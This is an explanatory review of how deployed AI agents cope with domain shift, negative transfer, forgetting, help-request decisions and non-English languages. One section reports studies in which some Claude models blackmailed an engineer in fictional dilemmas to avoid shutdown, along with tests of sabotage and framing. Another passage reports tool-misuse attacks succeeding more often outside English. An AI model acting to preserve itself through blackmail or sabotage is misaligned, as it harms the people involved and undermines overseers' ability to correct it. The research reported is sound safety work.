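# Domain Shift and Negative Transfer in Deployed AI Agents: Continual Learning and Knowing When to Call a Human

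## What changes when an agent leaves its training conditions

An AI agent is a language model, or a similar model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools or acting in the physical world. It runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory and carries out its actions. Developers train agents under one set of conditions, but people use them under others, which may involve a different language, newer software or a task nobody anticipated during training. Researchers call this difference domain shift. It is an old problem in machine learning because most of the field's methods assume that the training examples and the cases a model later handles come from the same distribution.

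An agent in unfamiliar conditions can rely on what it already knows, learn from the new conditions, or make a help request, which means stopping to ask a person for information, approval or a takeover. Each response has drawbacks. Existing knowledge may no longer apply. Learning can overwrite earlier abilities or lead the agent to apply a lesson from one job to another where it is wrong. An agent that asks about everything saves people little work. Separate branches of research study these responses, and each has produced a small piece of mathematics that helps interpret evidence from deployed agents.

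### Inputs, context and task

Suppose a maker of washing machines trains a customer service agent on its Irish business. The agent reads messages in English, looks up orders and decides whether to approve refunds under a 30-day return policy. The company then deploys the agent in Portugal, where customers can also buy heat pumps and have only 14 days to return products.

The inputs change, because messages arrive in Portuguese and describe noises and error codes that were rare in the training data. The right answer to a given complaint may be the same as in Ireland, provided the agent can read it. The context (the tools, rules and facts around the job) changes too. The order database has different field names, and a customer who writes on day 20 should now be refused a refund that an Irish customer would get. The wording of the message doesn't show that the rule is different. Part of the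 task is also new. Customers can't post a heat pump back, so the agent has to book a certified fitter, a job with steps and outcomes that its training never included.

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) lists four ways in which two domains can differ: the kind of input, the set of possible answers, how often each input occurs, and the rule that links inputs to answers. The Portuguese messages change the inputs, the 14-day limit changes the rule, and the fitter bookings add new answers. These categories are less distinct for agents. If the harness places the Portuguese rulebook in the model's instructions, the rule becomes part of the input, though the model may still follow its habit instead of the unfamiliar instruction. Engineers can therefore turn some changes in the rule into changes in the input, which are often easier to handle.

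An agent can also face a shift without entering a new domain. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight ways of updating a language model, separates change across "space", where the model enters a new domain, from change over time, where the task stays the same but the world drifts. For example, prices rise gradually, a regulator amends a rule on a certain date, or the agent's own bookings fill the fitters' calendar. Under slow drift, a learner does better if it keeps the patterns that persist from year to year. A dated rule change requires nearly the opposite, because the learner has to replace the old rule while leaving related knowledge unchanged.

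### A limit on the error in a new domain

How much of an agent's accuracy should survive the move? The best-known theoretical answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They treat a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that labels each input yes or no, and one of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then serves a new one. The training domain is the source and the new domain is the target. For every classifier in a given class of rules, they proved that

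target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

Source error is how often the classifier is wrong in the source domain. The distance d measures how much the two domains' input distributions differ, counting only differences that classifiers in the chosen class can detect. Any two classifiers in the class disagree with each other at some rate in each domain, and d is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

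The proof fits into a few sentences. Call the best single rule g. In the target domain, the classifier can be wrong only where g is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most half of d. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the classifier's source error, half of d, and the two errors of g, which together make λ. (The published theorem has one more term, which covers the uncertainty of estimating d from a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows.)

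With a source error of 4%, a half-distance of 6 points and a λ of 2%, the error in Portugal is at most 12% and may be much lower. The return rule produces a much worse case. Suppose that customers in both countries write identical messages, so that d is zero, and that 30% of requests arrive between day 15 and day 30. A classifier given the request but not the country will be wrong in one country whether it grants or refuses these requests. So λ is at least 30%, and a classifier that makes no errors in Ireland will get 30% of the Portuguese cases wrong.

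A large λ makes harmful transfer likely because, on the disputed cases, every training step that brings the agent closer to the Irish rule takes it further from the Portuguese one. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on error, so a large λ just removes a guarantee, and labelled examples from the new domain can still help the agent learn the new rule if someone notices that they are needed. An engineer can estimate d without labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and measuring its accuracy. No such test exists for λ, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes as a non-estimable term reflecting how hard the adaptation is to begin with. A monitor that watches for unfamiliar inputs would therefore detect the switch to Portuguese but not the 14-day rule.

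The theorem also concerns single yes-or-no decisions, while an agent makes many in sequence. If any one mistake causes a task to fail and mistakes are independent, an agent that errs on 2% of its steps completes about 67% of 20-step tasks. A shift that raises the error rate to 5% lowers that to about 36%, so a small change per step can nearly halve the number of completed tasks.

### Measuring what one task does to another

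Negative transfer means doing worse on a task because of what was learned on another. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned the phrase into something measurable:

negative transfer gap = target error with source data − target error without source data

Transfer is negative when the gap is above zero. Both runs must use the same learning algorithm, because otherwise a difference between algorithms could be mistaken for an effect of the data. The gap also depends on how much labelled data the target offers. When there is none, a learner that ignores the source performs so poorly that almost any experience helps, but when there is plenty, even a slightly different source can hurt. The agent's Irish experience may therefore help in its first week in Portugal but hurt by its tenth month.

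Continual learning extends the question to a whole sequence: the learner should improve from one experience after another, following its initial training, and keep its earlier abilities. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the learner on every task after each stage of training. Write R(i, j) for its accuracy on task j once it has finished training on task i, and let there be T tasks. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on an earlier task:

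backward transfer = average of R(T, i) − R(i, i), over tasks i = 1 to T − 1

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a later task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured it just before the learner starts training on that task:

forward transfer, against the untrained model = average of R(i − 1, i) − b(i), over tasks i = 2 to T

Here b(i) is the accuracy on task i before any training in the sequence. In 2017 that was the accuracy of a network with random weights. For a language model it is the accuracy of the base model before the first update, which is how *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses it.

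Other papers give the same name to a different quantity. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares the learner after it has trained on the later task with an independent model that trained on that task alone, whose accuracy is S(i) below. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, make the same comparison for agents that store notes:

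forward transfer, against a learner trained on the later task alone = average of R(i, i) − S(i), over tasks i = 2 to T

The two can have opposite signs. In the following invented results, the agent learns Irish refunds first and Portuguese heat pump cases second.

| Training so far | Accuracy on Irish refunds | Accuracy on Portuguese heat pumps |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 20% |
| Irish | 90% | 35% |
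| Irish, then Portuguese | 75% | 70% |
| Portuguese only | 45% | 80% |

Forward transfer is 35 − 20, or +15 points, when measured against the untrained model, and 70 − 80, or −10 points, when measured against the learner trained only on Portuguese cases. Both results are plausible because Irish training taught the agent to find an order and check a warranty, which helps from the first day, but also left it with a 30-day habit that local training never fully removed. Backward transfer is 75 − 90, or −15 points.

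The +15 is the relevant figure for a company that must open in Portugal before it has local training data. If the company has the data and is deciding whether to build on the Irish agent or start again from the base model, the relevant figure is the −10, which matches Wang and colleagues' definition of negative transfer. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two measures explicitly, but many papers report "forward transfer" without saying which they mean, so readers have to check the formulas before comparing results.

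### Two places to keep what an agent learns

The Portuguese lesson can end up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or in external memory, meaning text or code that the agent stores outside the weights and reads again later. The company could retrain the model on Portuguese transcripts, or the agent could keep a note that returns in Portugal close after 14 days. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional assignments, covers both with one formula:

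(new weights, new memory) = U(old weights, old memory, experience)

U is whatever procedure turns experience into an update. A frozen model's weights do not change during use, so only the memory differs between the two sides of the equation.

When an agent learns by updating its weights, new training can erase what it learned earlier. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got all of them right. They then taught it the sums that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget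 some of the first, but gradually. Strongly negative backward transfer has since been called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

Neural networks forget because they store everything they know in one shared set of weights. This sharing is useful because what a network learns about one input carries over to similar inputs, but it also means that learning a new item disturbs the old ones. Early remedies made the network use fewer units for each item, so that items overlapped less. This reduced forgetting, but French reports that the networks also generalised less well to new examples. Later experiments showed that a network that failed on every old item could relearn them quickly, so some of the forgetting was shallow.

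A learner needs enough stability to keep old abilities and enough plasticity to gain new ones, and crudely increasing one tends to reduce the other. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity problem. The right amount of stability depends on the kind of shift. If the agent continues to serve Ireland, it must still apply the 30-day rule there after the Portuguese training. If head office changes the Irish rule to 14 days, the agent must stop applying the old one. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls the failure to drop an outdated rule "catastrophic memorizing". The backward-transfer formula scores both cases the same way unless the tester updates the old exam when the rule changes.

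An agent with external memory can store a new note without erasing an old one, but Hu and colleagues argue that the conflict returns when the agent looks something up. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so old and new notes must share that space, and the agent may mistake an Irish note about refunds for a good match to a Portuguese request about refunds. A person can read, correct and delete notes, which nobody can yet do reliably with a belief spread over billions of weights.

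### When asking is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong if it acts alone, h the chance that the person it would ask is wrong, L the cost of an error, and c the cost of asking. Acting alone has an expected cost of pL. Asking costs c for certain, and the person may still get it wrong, which adds hL. Asking is cheaper when pL > hL + c, that is, when

(p − h)L > c

The rule closely resembles one in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), in which a classifier hands a case to an expert when its own expected error is higher than the expert's. The analysis can also include a penalty for each query. The paper traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If the person is never wrong, h drops out and the agent should ask whenever p is greater than c/L.

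Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the company €200 on average, a colleague's time costs €6, and colleagues are wrong 2% of the time. The agent should then ask a colleague whenever its own chance of error exceeds 0.02 + 6/200, or 5%. Asking costs an expected €10. In Ireland the agent errs on 3% of cases, so acting alone costs an expected €6 and it should act. In Portugal it errs on 25% of cases, so acting alone costs an expected €50 and it should ask.

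That calculation uses the true value of p, but the agent has only an estimate formed under the old conditions. If the estimate rises only from 3% to 4% when the true value rises to 25%, the agent computes (0.04 − 0.02) × €200 = €4, finds this is less than €6, and proceeds without asking. The company loses €40 on every such decision and sees no sign of trouble until complaints arrive. A needless question can waste at most €10 here, while failing to ask a necessary one can cost up to €190.

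An agent is well calibrated when its stated chance of being right matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) proved for a simple version of the asking problem, with an infallible human, that expected loss grows with the size of a constant bias in the agent's confidence, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. They also inferred eight language models' confidence in their own accuracy from how readily each one passed decisions to a person. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had an implied accuracy of 80% overall and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on loan approvals and as much as 27 points too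 high on spotting toxic comments. Stronger models may do better. Still, no single correction can fix an error that changes direction from one domain to the next, and a company that has checked its agent's calibration in Ireland knows little about how well calibrated it will be in Portugal.

The other quantities in the rule can also change. Colleagues in Dublin may know the Portuguese rules no better than the agent does. If their error rate rises to 23%, the rule has the agent act alone even though it is wrong a quarter of the time, and it would be more sensible to ask someone else or hold the case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) handles this by letting the expert's reliability vary over time in the comparison. The penalty for asking also changes, depending on how busy people are. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent can keep searching for an answer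 before asking anyone. In one worked case, the best policy is to ask at once when the penalty for a question is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

Much of this depends on p, which varies with the agent as much as with the situation. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that must diagnose its own breakdowns. The relevant accuracy is the robot's own, on the breakdowns it now has. With the paper's loss values, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask, even when a better classifier could have identified the fault. At 80% accuracy, the expected losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

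The company therefore has to measure p after the move, whether it applies the cost rule directly or uses conformal prediction, which uses a sample of checked cases to set the threshold for asking. It can afford to do this in the refund example. If the error rate is 25%, colleagues can estimate it to within about five percentage points by reviewing 300 randomly chosen Portuguese decisions at €6 each. That is precise enough to show that the rate is far above the 5% at which the agent should start asking. The review costs €1,800, as much as the company loses on 45 decisions that the agent should have passed to a person.

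## Agents trained in a few environments and tested in others

Developers can't train an agent on every job that customers will give it. A simulator where an agent can practise and be scored is expensive to build, and for a company's private systems it may be impossible. So developers train agents in a few environments and release them into many others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how training in one environment affects performance in others. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, in four text environments. WebShop is a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request. ALFWorld is a simulated household with tasks such as putting two knives in a drawer. SciWorld has similar tasks in a laboratory, with more possible actions and longer procedures. Sokoban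 is a puzzle where the agent pushes a box across a grid to a target.

The agent was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. At each step it reads a description of the task and the current state, writes out some reasoning and chooses an action, and the environment returns the next state. A successful attempt earns 10 points, a failed one earns nothing, and each invalid action costs 0.1. In every round of training the model tries 16 tasks, eight times each. The algorithm, called GRPO, then compares the eight attempts at the same task:

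advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes every action in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, but limits how far one update can change the model. If all eight fail in the same way, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

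Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld at first, so it had little to learn from there. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. They trained the "lightly trained" model with 20 rounds of reinforcement learning in WebShop. They trained the "warmed-up" model to imitate transcripts. Most of these were expert demonstrations from SciWorld, and the rest were the lightly trained model's attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then gave each model 150 rounds of reinforcement learning in a single environment. The table below gives success rates in per cent, with the training environment in bold.

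| Starting model | Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly trained | None yet | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| | ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| Warmed-up | None yet | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| | ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
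| | WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

The warmed-up model gained 20 to 61 points in whichever environment it trained in, but its scores fell in all the others, by 4.4 points on average. The lightly trained model had larger losses, up to 19 points, though its Sokoban score rose slightly in both cases. These losses are negative transfer, but those in WebShop are also partly forgetting, because both starting models had recently trained there. The lightly trained model had never practised in ALFWorld, so the drop in its score there from 25.8% to 10.8% after training in WebShop is a clearer case of negative transfer.

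### Which environments did less harm

Liu and colleagues ranked the four training environments by how well the warmed-up agents did in the other three. SciWorld came first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Realism did not predict the order, since Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, ranked above ALFWorld, a simulated household. Similarity between environments did not predict it either. SciWorld's tasks resemble ALFWorld's, but the agent trained in ALFWorld solved only 10% of SciWorld's tasks, while the agent trained in Sokoban solved 13%.

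Two other properties looked more promising. The first is state information richness, which Liu and colleagues measured as the average number of characters in a description of the current state. It was about 3,100 in Sokoban and WebShop, 2,900 in SciWorld and 1,600 in ALFWorld. The second is planning complexity, the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. It was between 42 and 44 in Sokoban, SciWorld and ALFWorld, and 34 in WebShop. Sokoban and SciWorld, the two environments that did the least harm, are fairly high on both measures, while WebShop is low on planning complexity and ALFWorld is low on state information richness.

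This is weak evidence. Neither property alone puts the four environments in the observed order, and Liu and colleagues looked for properties after they had the ranking. They call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". The planning measure is also largely a measure of failure, so an environment that is hard for the starting model will score high whether or not it requires long plans. At the success rates in the table, failed attempts account for about 43 of Sokoban's 44 steps and 31 of WebShop's 34.

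Training in ALFWorld did the most harm to performance in other environments, but it also produced the largest gain in its own, so the amount of learning might explain the harm. To test this, Liu and colleagues doubled the training in Sokoban, which raised the gain there to 68 points, more than the ALFWorld agent's 61. The Sokoban agent still did better in WebShop, with 36.9% against 30.5%, so the amount of learning can't be the whole explanation. But its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, just below the ALFWorld agent's, so training on a box puzzle no longer had its surprising advantage over training on household tasks as preparation for laboratory work.

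Liu and colleagues ran an intervention, which gives better evidence than a ranking. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the state, such as a remark that the wall is blue or that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same. Compared with training without this text, 11 of 15 scores in other environments rose, three fell and one did not change, with an average gain of 2.8 points. Scores in the training environment changed little. However, 14 of the 15 scores were still below those of the starting model, so the extra text reduced the loss but did not remove it.

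So adding distracting text probably improves transfer, but this doesn't show that short states caused ALFWorld's poor ranking. If they had, agents trained there should have gained the most from the added text. But with the warmed-up model they gained 1.2 points on average, while agents trained in WebShop, whose states were already twice as long, gained 4.4. More likely, the changing, irrelevant text helps by stopping an agent from relying on the fixed wording of one environment, however long that wording is. Robotics researchers vary the lighting and textures in their simulators for a similar reason.

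### Earlier training and written reasoning

The warm-up affected which skills the model kept when it was later trained in a different environment. Training in Sokoban cut the lightly trained model's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, but the warmed-up model's score only fell from 38.3% to 34.0%. The warm-up had included unfiltered WebShop transcripts, so even failed attempts may help a model retain what it learns about an environment. The warm-up had not included Sokoban. Training in WebShop cut the warmed-up model's Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the lightly trained model's score barely changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervised training protects performance in the domains it covers but makes losses in other domains worse. The evidence for those greater losses comes only from Sokoban, where both models started with low scores.

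Written reasoning mattered more. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that chose actions without first reasoning step by step. Scores in other environments fell in 13 of 17 comparisons, sometimes to almost zero. The warmed-up agent trained in ALFWorld solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Results in the training environment were mixed, and the agent trained in Sokoban had a success rate there of 75% without reasoning and 50% with it. A developer who looked only at the Sokoban score would switch reasoning off and more than halve that agent's success rate in ALFWorld. Reasoning was off in both training and testing, so some of the loss may come from testing without it and not from what the agent learned.

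### A study that found small gains

Two months later, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result with the same algorithm in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model, in one of five environments at a time. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items) and BabyAI (navigating a grid world). The smaller model gained an average of 3.3 points in environments it had not trained in and the larger one 3.4, compared with average gains of 51 and 41 points in the training environment.

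The two studies can be compared directly on the pair of environments they share.

| Model | Trained in WebShop, tested in ALFWorld | Trained in ALFWorld, tested in WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, lightly trained (Liu and colleagues) | 25.8 → 10.8 | 34.4 → 15.2 |
| Llama 8B, warmed-up (Liu and colleagues) | 21.9 → 17.0 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| Qwen 3B (Xi and colleagues) | 13.2 → 23.1 | 15.3 → 21.9 |
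| Qwen 7B (Xi and colleagues) | 26.6 → 24.1 | 28.6 → 34.3 |

All four Llama scores fell and three of the four Qwen scores rose. One reason may be that the Llama models had already trained in WebShop and could lose what they had recently learned, while Xi and colleagues began with models that had no such training. The model families and the details of the environments also differ. Liu and colleagues' version of ALFWorld gives the agent a list of permitted actions at every step, whereas in Xi and colleagues' version the agent has to work them out.

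That detail could matter, because Xi and colleagues blame such a list for their own worst case. Of their five environments, only BabyAI supplies one. Training there lowered the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%, and they argue that the agent had come to depend on the list and chose invalid actions without it. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%.

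Useful habits also carried over. The untrained 7B model tended to paste an entire shopping request into the search bar. Training in SearchQA taught it to search for the key details instead, and its WebShop score rose from 28.6% to 47.1%.

These results also suggest that environments can't be ranked by their properties alone. TextCraft was the worst of the five training environments for the 3B model, which lost 0.7 points elsewhere, and the best for the 7B model, which gained 6.7. What a model learns from an environment seems to depend on what it can already do. Both studies used small models from 2024, so their averages are weak evidence of how much a leading model of late 2026 would gain or lose. In both, however, a large gain in training did not predict performance elsewhere.

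Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort the trained agents' failures into eight types. In every setting, more than 10% of failures were cases in which the agent became convinced that it had the answer or had finished a key step, and stopped checking. An agent with this habit will underestimate its chance of error and ask for help too rarely. Xi and colleagues suspect that training causes the habit, but they compared trained agents in familiar and unfamiliar environments, which can't show whether the models had it before training.

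### Whether good conduct carries over

Safety training can also fail to transfer. Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. When researchers gave the models tools and placed them in fictional dilemmas, some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to the gap between chat and tool use. They think that in situations the safety training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

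Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced dilemmas similar to those in the tests and declined to do wrong. The model's average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such cases in its training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors.

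A dataset less similar to the test worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, with no tools and no threat to the AI. This dataset produced the same improvement on the test with 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. The results depended partly on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

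In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also added tool definitions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat training. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster. Irrelevant text had a similar effect in Liu and colleagues' environments. In both cases, varied training inputs seem to have made what the models learned less dependent on the setting they learned it in.

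Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended behaviour, then gave both the same alignment training (training in the values and conduct the developer wants). The two models generalised to different values.

It is less certain how long such gains last. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at making the model harmless. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, to multi-turn audits, and to larger models. Anthropic notes that the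 experiment did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of training eroded skills.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, has since been more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By May, Anthropic had already applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. The two assessments are compatible, because several of the datasets that Kutasov and colleagues tried had little effect even on the dilemmas they were meant to fix, and they found the ones that worked by trying many variants. They don't fully understand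 why those worked, so a developer who adapts the methods to a new kind of agent has to test that agent's conduct as well as its skill.

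## Agents working in languages other than English

Language is one of the cleaner tests of domain shift because researchers can change the language of a request while keeping the task, tools and correct outcome the same. In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated the user requests in 805 tasks from four established English benchmarks into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi. They left the websites, code and documents in English, as they are for many real users.

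The loss depended on the task. GAIA is a set of questions that an assistant answers by searching the web and reading files. An agent running on OpenAI's o1 model got 47.4% of them right in English and an average of 35.8% in the other languages. On mathematics problems and software repair, the average losses were only 0.1 and 1.3 points, probably because those requests consist largely of equations and code, which are the same in every language.

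Safety also fell in languages other than English. The fourth benchmark consists of attacks meant to make an agent misuse its tools. These attacks succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5-mini in 32.7% of English cases and 47.3% of non-English cases. In the worst language, the success rate was 27 percentage points higher than in English.

Native speakers checked a quarter of the translations and rated 94% of those as still answerable, but they did not rate whether the expected answers still matched the questions. For *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026), linguists reviewed the GAIA tasks again in five languages and changed between 81% and 100% of the tasks in each. The correct answer to one question was CUB, the three-letter Olympic code for Cuba, but the Arabic answer key had the word for a lion cub, so an agent that answered correctly would have been marked wrong. The table shows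 success rates in per cent before and after the corrections.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (not translated) | 66.7 | 73.9 | 79.4 |
| Arabic | 32.1 → 47.3 | 34.6 → 52.1 | 32.1 → 49.1 |
| German | 47.3 → 63.6 | 49.7 → 66.7 | 49.7 → 66.7 |
| Hindi | 34.6 → 60.0 | 38.2 → 63.6 | 29.7 → 62.4 |
| Korean | 33.3 → 62.4 | 34.6 → 64.8 | 33.3 → 58.8 |
| Portuguese | 47.3 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 65.5 | 49.1 → 63.0 |

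The average gap between English and the other languages shrank from 34 points to 13, so errors in the benchmark may account for about three-fifths of the original gap. The true share could be lower, because the linguists also adapted some tasks to local settings, such as replacing American highways with Korean roads, which may have made them easier. Benchmark errors are less likely to explain the safety result, because that kind of test doesn't depend on a translated answer key.

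### Losses in newer models

In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) tested customer service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino, changing the language of one part of the job at a time. Three models had an average success rate of 62% in English. The rate was 61% when only the conversation was in another language and 55% when only the tool descriptions were, though the second figure covers just two of the models. It fell to 51% when the conversation, tools, company policies and database were all in the other language. This suggests that, for the washing machine company in Portugal, customers' messages in Portuguese would cause less trouble than a Portuguese rulebook and order system.

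The success rate in the full version was lowest in Thai, at 45%, and highest in Mandarin, at 58%. Native speakers reviewed 200 Thai passages and found no error serious enough to change the correct action, so poor translation is probably not the main reason for the low Thai score. In every version, the agents' most common faults included skipping a required step and breaking company policy.

Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, tested seven models on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps, which they translated into ten languages. They counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. By that measure, every model scored lower outside English, with drops ranging from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for a small Qwen 3.6 model. The largest drops were in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 82.7% to 73.6%. But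 users want the first attempt to work, and on single attempts Claude's score fell by 14 points.

Caciolai and colleagues then used an AI system to sort Claude's failures by cause. It attributed 55% of the gap to Claude, 35% to translation errors and 10% to mistakes by the automatic grader. People who rechecked 140 of the failures agreed with 91% of its classifications. If those shares apply to the 14 points, Claude's own errors account for about 8 of them.

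They also compared four Qwen 3.5 models and concluded that the gap doesn't close with scale, because English led by 8.1 points in the weakest model and 12.7 in the strongest. But scores roughly doubled between those two models, so the gap narrowed slightly in relative terms. Based on their averages, the success rate in the other languages rose from about 55% of the English rate to 60%.

*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) covers the most languages, with 699 tasks in 23 languages. It groups them by resource level, which broadly reflects how much training material is available. The high group is English, Chinese, Japanese, French, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. The medium group includes Korean, Hindi, Thai and Turkish, and the low group includes Tamil, Kazakh, Burmese and Khmer. The table gives single-attempt success rates in per cent.

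| Model | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 43.9 | 36.8 |

These models score only 1 to 4 points lower in the medium group than in the high group, but 6 to 10 points lower in the low group. The loss relative to English alone may be larger, because the high group's average includes English. However, translation quality was lowest in the low group, and human experts checked translations only for the seven high-resource languages, while a model rated the rest. Qwen 3.8 Max scored about 5 points more than Qwen 3.7 Max in every group, so the gaps between groups stayed about the same. Developers have since released stronger models, and these results can't show whether their gaps are smaller.

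### A tool call that fails although the model understood

Suppose a user asks an assistant, in Chinese, for a seven-day weather forecast for New York. The assistant has several tools, each described in English, and correctly picks `get_weather`, which has two fields, `location` and `days`. It sets `days` to 7 and copies the city's name from the request, so `location` becomes 纽约. That is the right name for New York in Chinese, but the weather service lists its cities in English, so it finds no match and the user gets no forecast.

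In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) identify a dominant kind of failure in multilingual tool use, in which the model fills in a tool call in the user's language when the tool requires English. They tested 13 models on requests in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language, and had speakers of each language check the translations. To separate this fault from poor comprehension, they also tested translated requests in which the words the tool needed stayed in English. Errors fell sharply, and some models did as well as they had in English or better. A call had to match the expected text exactly, so 纽约 would be marked wrong if the expected text was "New York", although a real weather service that recognised both names would accept it.

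Models also make the opposite mistake. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, describe a Spanish speaker who asks to add "pan sin gluten" to an order. The model picks the right tool but enters "gluten-free bread", which a Spanish catalogue doesn't contain. Telling the model always to use English would fix the weather request but break the bread order. The correct language depends on the tool, so each field's description needs to specify it.

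### Other sources of loss

Luo and colleagues found that models working in Igbo seldom copied Igbo words into tool calls, but more often misread what the user wanted.

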